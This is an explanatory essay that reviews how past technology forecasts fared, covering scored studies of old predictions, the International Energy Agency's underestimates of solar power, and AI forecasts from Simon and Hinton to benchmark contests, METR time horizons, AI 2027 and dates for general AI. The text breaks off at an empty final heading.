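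A new argument is not necessarily wrong because it treats present limits as permanent. People who expected the Segway to fail because of its price and the width of pavements reasoned this way, and they were right. To learn how often such reasoning misleads, someone would have to score a full set of the forecasts that rely on it, not only the famous errors.

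## Long-range technology forecasts scored afterwards

Since the 1970s, a few researchers have scored old collections of predictions, counting both hits and misses. Their scores are the closest thing to an error rate in the history of forecasting. They also provide evidence on whether informed people more often predict too much or too little, which the famous blunders cannot show.

### Predictions of change and of no change

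Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

Wise also compared predictions that things would stay as they were with predictions of change, and found no significant difference in accuracy. A dismissal is a prediction that one part of life will stay as it is. If the famous blunders were typical, such predictions should have failed far more often than predictions of change, but in Wise's collection they did not. They were not significantly more accurate either, though someone who says that nothing much will come of an invention may feel that he is taking the cautious position.

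The finding has limits. "No significant difference" can mean that two groups did equally well or that the sample was too small to show a difference. Predicting that people will keep heating their houses with coal is also rather different from predicting that aeroplanes will never fly, though both are predictions that the status quo will continue. And Wise had to judge for himself which predictions were on their way to coming true.

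He found one clear difference: people predicted the effects of a technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Krugman was making the harder kind of forecast when he predicted the internet's effect on the economy.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Krugman had scored Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list by himself. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright gave the same 100 "very likely" innovations to a panel of eight experts from industry and universities. According to Muehlhauser, each judge worked alone and scored every forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through 3 ("Not Yet"), to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

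The judges gave the highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. They gave the lowest marks to Kahn and Wiener's two forecasts of human hibernation (one for hours, one for months), digging with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. About 80 per cent of the computing and communication forecasts were correct, which is a more suitable base rate for a forecast about the internet than Krugman's one in three.

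Albright's judges differed greatly over how many of the forecasts had come true. They agreed on clearly worded forecasts, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, but disagreed on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Nobody gave the same list to other experts in 1967, so there is no way to tell how hard the forecasts were to get right.

A more serious weakness is that scoring a list of expected innovations can hardly reveal that the forecasters expected too little. An item that fails to appear counts as promising too much, but an innovation they underrated is left off the list and never scored. The 55 failures therefore do not show on their own that Kahn and Wiener mainly promised too much. Krugman could think of no important omission, which is some evidence that they did.

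Muehlhauser argues that the failures do show overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that some responsible people would argue "a great likelihood" for each of the 100 innovations on their first list, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. They called the innovations on their second, less likely list "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, each of the 100 had a probability above 83 per cent, and at least 83 should have arrived.

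Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the items had a good chance, say between 65 and 90 per cent, though Muehlhauser thinks this more generous reading is less plausible. Those items alone should then have produced between 58 and 86 successes, so 45 is still too few. Kahn and Wiener did say that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with a list headed "very likely".

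### Early, late or never

Muehlhauser then commissioned a study with a larger sample. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 reports that governments, industry bodies and research institutes published between 1964 and 2000. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead, and they concerned population, economics and energy as well as technology. Analysts at Mullins's company, Bryce Space and Technology, could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of the 128 technology forecasts, 47 (37 per cent) succeeded.

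Mullins reports that the dates given in long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. In an earlier project involving some of the same people, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also observed that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. In their paper, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, they tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy.

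The comparison leaves out events that never happened, because they have no date, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that forecasters lean neither way. Mullins dropped 12 extreme cases and analysed the remaining 423 forecasts. By the time her team checked, 236 of the forecast events had occurred and 187, or 44 per cent, had not. Including those 187 shifts the balance towards promising too much. Not all of them count as overpromising, though, because a forecast that a country's economy would grow by some percentage is not a promise in the way that a forecast of a moon base is.

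The forecasts based on expert opinion erred in both directions. Only about a third of the events the experts predicted had happened, but those that did came on average six years sooner than predicted. Nearly all of these forecasts came from a single study that the research institute RAND published in 1964. The way the forecasts were worded may explain some of the earliness. For example, the RAND panel expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in service since 1942.

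Forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 49 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for expert opinion. One of these figures rests on three reports and the other on essentially one, so the gap may be due as much to the questions as to the method. Mullins also claims that every method beat an uninformed guess, which she put at 21 per cent, but by her own figures the experts scored below that. She tested only whether they were demonstrably worse than guessing, and failing to show that they were worse does not show that they were better.

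Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that we can learn little from old forecasts. He was not convinced by Mullins's baseline for guessing, and he found that forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Many of their statements were also too vague to score. In 1964, for example, the RAND panel predicted a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true, and when, depends on whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions.

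### How the marking rules decide the score

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Muehlhauser had worked on this question, commissioned another test. Arb Research, a small consultancy, collected more than 400 predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty. Excluding the ambiguous ones, about 45 per cent were right, and Heinlein did worse than the other two.

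Karnofsky wrote that the record of past futurists seemed "fine", given that they had been looking decades ahead and had not taken the trouble that a careful forecaster would. His reading is reasonable, but he had a stake in it, because he was publishing a series of essays whose argument about the importance of this century relied on long-range forecasts.

In the same year, Dan Luu scored a different group, mostly professional futurists, much more harshly. He gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent. Luu thought that the forecasters who did well had studied a subject in detail, while Kurzweil had relied on exponential progress. Hines, a futurist who collects such scores, reports that Kurzweil marked his own predictions and claimed 78 per cent were exactly right and only 3 per cent were wrong. Hines and his colleagues gave their own work about 67 per cent. Some of the gap between Kurzweil's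 two scores could come from marking different predictions, but not much of it, unless he was far more accurate in one set than in the other.

Asimov's scores differ just as widely. A study in the files of the Center for Inquiry (1997) compared experts with self-declared psychics. The experts scored 16 per cent and the psychics 6 per cent, or 35 and 14 per cent when partial hits counted. Asimov scored zero. The experts made about seven predictions each. If Asimov made seven, each with a 45 per cent chance of success, the chance of missing them all would be less than 2 per cent. A different choice of predictions or a stricter judge is therefore a more likely explanation than bad luck.

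One of Asimov's predictions can be marked right or wrong, depending on how strict the judge is. In 1964, after visiting the World's Fair in New York, he wrote that by 2014 people would see as well as hear whoever they telephoned. This could mean that video calls would be possible, which was true for anyone with a smartphone, or that they would be normal, which was false because most telephone calls were still sound only. Even on the first reading, a judge who also considers difficulty will give him little credit, because the telephone company was showing a working video telephone at the fair.

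Mullins's analysts followed the first rule. For example, they would count a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 as fulfilled, because somebody had built one, but not a forecast that flying cars would be common by then. A writer who makes fifty predictions of each kind could score anywhere from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero, even if nobody disputed the facts.

The percentages from these studies therefore do not measure a single underlying rate, although several happen to lie between a third and a half. Comparisons within one study are safer, because the same judge applied the same rules throughout. In such comparisons, Albright's panel and Fye's team both found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than others, and neither Wise nor Mullins found that experts had much of an advantage.

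### Thirty years of solar projections

Energy forecasts avoid most of these problems because they give numbers and dates. Governments and other modellers rely on the *World Energy Outlook*, published annually by the International Energy Agency (IEA). In 2025, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in pv magazine, a solar industry trade publication, that the agency's projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but far too low for solar power.

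*Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) gives an early example. The agency expected solar capacity to grow by between 16 and 32 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010, but it grew by an average of 38 per cent. Over a decade, growth of 19 per cent a year multiplies capacity by about 6, while 38 per cent multiplies it by 25.

Later outlooks missed by more. A campaign group's analysis of the 2015 edition, covered in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, found that the main scenario kept yearly additions below their 2013 level until at least 2035. Three years later the main scenario had additions declining to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). (A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their full output only in strong sun.)

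| Projection | IEA scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total capacity, 1998–2010 | 16–32% a year | 38% a year on average |
| New capacity each year, from the 2015 outlook | Below the 2013 level (about 40 gigawatts) until at least 2035 | 593 gigawatts in 2024 |
| New capacity each year, from the 2018 outlook | Declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035 | 593 gigawatts in 2024 |

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how the agency's modellers repeated the error each year. They raised their starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. He discusses a chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that shows actual installations as a steep curve, with each year's projection branching off as a nearly flat line.

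A forecast of flat annual additions implies a sharp slowdown in percentage growth, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a country has 100 gigawatts of solar panels and adds 30 in a year, which is growth of 30 per cent. If it keeps adding 30 a year, growth falls to 23 per cent in the second year and 7.5 per cent in the eleventh, when the total has reached 400. People who misjudge compound growth by intuition make a similar mistake, but the agency used computer models, so intuition probably doesn't fully explain its forecasts.

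The link between installation and price made the error worse. Creutzig reports that the price of solar panels had fallen by around 23 per cent with each doubling of installed capacity. In the example above, going from 100 gigawatts to 400 takes two doublings and cuts the price by 41 per cent. Growth of 38 per cent a year would take the total to about 2,500 gigawatts in the same ten years and cut the price by 70 per cent. A modeller who assumes slow installation therefore forecasts high prices, which then seem to justify the assumption.

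Forecasters had respectable reasons to expect a slowdown. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) mentions the main ones in the literature of the time, which were intermittent sunshine and the difficulty of storing electricity. Modellers also represented climate policy as a single price on carbon, which left out the German and Californian schemes that drove early demand, and they ignored householders who would pay extra for panels on their own roofs. Hostility to solar power is a poor explanation for the low forecasts, because Greenpeace, which campaigned for solar, published the most optimistic scenarios between 2007 and 2010, and those were also too low.

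The usual defence is that these were scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) gives "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel today", based on current data and policies. If governments then adopt stronger policies, the outcome will differ, but the scenario was not wrong about what it described. This is a fair defence of any one edition, and it explains some of the pattern, since governments did keep adding support for solar power.

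Policy changes do not explain the whole miss. Prices also fell, and after several editions with the same miss, a modeller could have allowed for that. The agency also publishes a scenario that assumes policies strong enough for the world to reach net zero emissions by 2050. In the 2022 version, yearly solar additions peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, and the world came within about 10 per cent of that in 2024. It is odd that the world nearly matched the peak 16 years early under much weaker policies, even though the scenario is only one possible route to net zero and others could include more solar power.

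Readers treat the scenarios as forecasts anyway. RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* notes that when the agency published its 2025 outlook, many people were asking which scenario was the most likely future. A minister deciding how many power lines to build needs an answer.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer argue for a world that runs entirely on renewable energy, so they are not neutral critics. They expect solar installations to reach perhaps 3,000 gigawatts a year during the 2030s, and it is too early to score that forecast.

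*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) made an optimistic projection that already looks too high. It extended the growth of solar energy since 1983, which had averaged 42.5 per cent a year, and calculated that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy in 2027, though it warned that this was only an extrapolation. With a year to go, the share is still in single figures. Over the decade to 2024, simply trusting that growth rate would have been almost as wrong as assuming constant additions, but in the other direction. The world had roughly 180 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2014 and about 2,200 at the end of 2024. Adding 40 gigawatts a year would have given 580, too low by a factor of nearly four, and growing at 42.5 per cent a year would have given about 6,200, too high by a factor of nearly three.

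### When forecasts come out too low and when too high

The solar projections, like Stoll's article, are a selected case, because people remember them for being so wrong. They are still useful because the same modellers were overestimating other technologies. Creutzig found that the modellers had been too optimistic about the costs of solar power's rivals, and in some cases had not foreseen that those costs would rise. The scenarios gave large roles to nuclear power and to capturing carbon dioxide from coal plants and storing it underground. A general bias against new technology cannot explain errors in both directions.

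Differences between the technologies offer a better explanation. Solar panels are small, identical and made by the million, so manufacturers get a lot of practice and each buyer risks little. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* makes the same point about heat pumps and electric cars, and adds that their growth is especially hard to project. Nuclear stations and carbon-capture plants are huge projects that engineers adapt to each site, and their builders may complete only a few in a career.

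*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, then estimated from the answers how fast its costs would fall. They did not ask experts to forecast costs directly, which experts do badly. For solar panels, wind turbines and concentrated solar power, the method's cost ranges overlapped with between 83 and 100 per cent of the actual costs. The test was retrospective, on technologies whose history was already known, so it probably overstates the method's accuracy. Other modellers lacked such a method, and *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

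Mobile phones, which forecasters in 1980 also badly underrated, fit the same description. So do computers, though Kahn and Wiener predicted most of the developments in computing. Forecasts therefore seem most likely to be too low when a product is cheap to copy, has been improving by a steady percentage for years, and already has buyers, and the forecaster works from its present price or sales. That last condition, the forecaster's method, is the easiest to correct.

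Forecasts that overestimate progress are mostly about fields other than electronics. Many of Kahn and Wiener's worst forecasts were for technologies that needed a breakthrough in biology, needed the public to accept something alarming, or, like missile defence, had to work against an opponent who would adapt. None of these problems gets easier at a predictable rate as factories produce more. Kay concluded from the futurology of the 1960s that electronics was the exception, and that its extraordinary progress had misled people about how fast everything else was changing.

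Mass production does not guarantee success if few people want the product, as the Segway showed. Forecasters also cannot tell from a component's steady improvement what people will do with it. Wise found this hardest to predict, and it may be why Kurzweil could still score only 7 per cent, although he took exponential progress more seriously than almost anyone.

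## Forecasts about AI compared with what happened

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped write some of the earliest AI programs, wrote in a 1965 book that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. No such machine existed by 1985. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

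Famous promises about AI, like famous dismissals, are a selective sample, and computer scientists as a group were more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll that the British AI researcher Donald Michie took of 67 British and American computer scientists in about 1972. Hardly any expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years, and the most common answer was more than 50 years.

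In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities a program must search grows explosively with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 sequences after five steps and 10²⁰ after twenty, so a program that solves a toy puzzle by searching will fail on a real problem. The council then cut its support for much of British AI research.

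Lighthill was right that AI had fallen short of its early promises, and right about the limits of the methods of his day. Researchers later got around the combinatorial explosion with programs that learn from examples which options are worth considering. Like Rutherford on atomic power, Lighthill was wrong only if he meant his verdict to cover methods that nobody had yet developed.

Doubt about AI was still common in 2006, when 123 people at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than 50 years.

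### Radiologists since 2016

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

American hospitals kept training radiologists despite Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop. In 2025 they offered a record of more than 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, and they were struggling to fill vacancies for qualified radiologists. A student who avoided the field because of that advice would have missed out on a secure and very well-paid job.

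Hinton's forecast about what software could do was early, but programs now match radiologists in tests at spotting some conditions. His forecast about what that would mean for jobs was wrong. Most of these programs look for only a few conditions each, and radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hospitals have also been ordering more scans. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His mistake fits Wise's finding that a technology's effects are harder to predict than the technology itself.

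### Test scores from 2021 to 2025

Underestimates became easier to document once researchers began asking for forecasts of scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems for comparing AI models. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores that any model would reach on four of them. The hardest was MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. The forecasters expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9 per cent to 12.7 per cent by June 2022. On 30 June 2022, Google researchers announced that their model Minerva had scored 50.3 per cent, which the forecasters had not expected until about 2025.

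When Steinhardt first saw the forecasts, he thought they were surprisingly optimistic. Minerva's developers trained a language model on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its working, and took its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Much of the evidence for the last two techniques came out in early 2022, so the forecasters would have had to allow for improvements they could not name.

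People who mention the contest usually quote only the MATH result, which the forecasters greatly underestimated. They also guessed too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (57.1 per cent, against an actual 67.5). Their forecasts were slightly too low for recognising actions in videos (73.0 against 75.3) and slightly too high for classifying images altered to fool the model (70.4 against 66.6).

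A larger test began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

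| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four of these results depended on progress in language models, so a single mistake about how fast those models would improve could explain every row. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500.

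The same superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The energy modellers who underrated solar panels had also overrated carbon capture, so a general bias against new technology does not explain the forecasters' errors or the modellers'.

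Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favored both rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but did not beat extending the trend.

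The organisers also found no consistent link between accuracy on these questions and views on the risk of human extinction. Someone who underestimated how fast MATH scores would rise may therefore still be right about the danger.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in the industry, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*.

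The forecast was clearly too low, but the test was very small. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set had 15 problems, and that four models had solved one each by the time the panel was asked. The median expert was in effect expecting two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The same reader noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, and that GPT-5.2 added only two more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53 per cent. If that score is for a set of the same size, it means eight correct answers, so the two accounts differ by three problems.

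The panel's other forecast was for the 80 per cent time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. METR estimates it by giving models tasks that people have also done and working out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When the institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

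The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the experts had forecast for the year had already happened, though their forecast was not yet wrong. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December.

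Forecasters who expected rapid progress also guessed too low. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's 50 per cent horizon would rise from just under 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she already thought this was too conservative, she recalls in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had also predicted that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. Over the summer she decided that AI had proved her wrong, but when she looked again, the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

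Todd, a panel member who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists expected. It passed 90 per cent in September. Todd has argued for years that very capable AI may come soon, so he had a reason to emphasise underestimates, but he published the figures for his own misses.

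The Millennium Prize Problems are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, and each carries a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Mathematicians may need years to check the proof, so neither forecast has failed yet, but few people expected even a serious claim so early. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict such progress in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

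### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then improves itself to far beyond human ability during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development due after 12 months takes about 18. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

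| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached that value in October |

The size of the miss depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging, they got results between 58 and 66 per cent. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84. They preferred grouping, the less flattering method, which makes their assessment more believable. For the time horizon, progress ran at 104 per cent of the pace in their model but only 66 per cent of the pace in their published graph, because an error made the graph show faster progress than the model predicted.

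*AI 2027* also described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, and such a scenario tends to put developments earlier than the dates by which they have an even chance of happening. This is because progress can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before the present. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's even-odds date for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. This explains some of the gap, though few people who read a scenario called *AI 2027* will have finished it thinking of the 2030s.

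By the autumn of 2026, some developments had outpaced the scenario. According to Todd, its writers expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that AI was speeding up AI research by less than they had predicted. Nine months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the first detailed outside estimate of that effect at a leading company.

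Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

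Comparing METR's findings with *AI 2027* requires caution because METR measured how fast scores on easily checked tasks were rising, while *AI 2027* described how much faster research itself would go. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

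The heads of AI companies have a poorer record on dated predictions. In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Two months later Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed, along with Hinton's remark about radiologists. It marks only one of its five settled forecasts as correct, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

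Five forecasts are far too few to estimate an error rate, especially as the website deliberately picks the "loudest" ones. Its verdict on Altman is harsh, because he wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, and programmers did adopt coding agents quickly in 2025. In October 2025, Amodei said that his prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers, but he had not limited the original forecast to those companies.

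Todd judges the company leaders more kindly. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. A student choosing a career could tolerate a delay of up to a year, but it could bankrupt a company that had borrowed money against the promised date.

### The moving date of general AI

Many forecasters also try to predict when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but a steady shift in one direction would suggest that the forecasters keep making the same mistake.

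Over several years, forecasters have come to expect artificial general intelligence much sooner. Estimates on the forecasting website Metaculus fell from 50 years to about five, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.

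Forecast dates for general AI did not move steadily closer in 2025 and 2026. The median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system went from about 2031 at the start of 2025 to about 2033 at the end, even though models were beating the forecasts for test scores. On 26 July 2026 Metaculus listed October 2032 for this question and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system. The question about the first general system requires one that can assemble a model car as well as converse and pass exams, so progress in language models alone cannot settle it.

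The panel's median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the panel's demanding definition, a system must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Sarma and colleagues found that rewording a question without changing its definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The gap between 2032 and 2050 is therefore partly due to differences between the questions. Müller and Bostrom noted years ago that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made, and the experts' date of 2050 was 24 years ahead.

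Some people who follow AI closely revised their forecasts again in 2026. In August the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and it published another update after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi approves of the direction of such revisions but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, because the companies had already described the acceleration. He also warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. These revisions are changes of opinion, so they are not further evidence that earlier forecasts were wrong.

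### The forecasts side by side

The table lists some forecasts that events have at least partly tested. "Too high" means the forecaster expected more or faster progress than occurred, and "too low" means the reverse.

| Forecast | Made in | Forecaster | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any human work by 1985 | 1965 | Simon | They could not | Too high |
| Deep learning beats radiologists within about five years, so training should stop | 2016 | Hinton | Record number of US training places in 2025 | Too high |
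| 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters | 50.3% | Too low |
| 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | Superforecasters | Gold in July 2025 | Too low |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Musk | Marked as missed | Too high |
| AI writes 90% of code within six months | March 2025 | Amodei | Not reached across the industry | Too high |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 74.5% | Too high |
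| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | April 2025 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion | Too low |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Late 2025 | Panel's experts | At least 33% | Too low |
| 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Panel's experts | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low |

Some forecasts have underestimated AI's real-world effects and overestimated its test scores. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected people to be using AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Forecasts for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified were too high. Even the AI 2025 survey, whose respondents had no scenario to defend, predicted 88 per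 cent by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 per cent.

Panels of specialists and superforecasters mostly guessed too low on both AI test results and revenue, while company leaders mostly promised too much. Company leaders also tend to forecast larger changes, such as agents transforming what firms produce. Most panellists correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

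### Which questions people ask

The record score on a test cannot fall. If the record is 7 per cent and someone predicts 14, the prediction can be too high by at most 7 points but too low by as many as 86. The largest errors about benchmarks will therefore be underestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in each direction. Comparisons of forecasts should count how often they were too low as well as by how much.

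Researchers also tend to build new tests around tasks that current models fail but might soon learn, and to drop those tests once models master them. Sarma and colleagues report that models often master leading benchmarks within two years. They also mention *contamination*, which happens when test problems end up in the text companies use to train their models. Contamination can raise a score above what was forecast without a matching gain in ability.

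Some survey questions are flawed. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's report*, an online post about the panel, objects that one question offered only slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, leaving no suitable answer for someone who expected less than the slow scenario. A second complaint was that the question asked panellists to predict how their colleagues would vote in 2030, but the institute presented the answers as probabilities. A forecaster could expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress almost impossible. The institute revised its report after the criticism, as a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges. The forecasts of test scores do not depend on that question.

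### High scores and useful work

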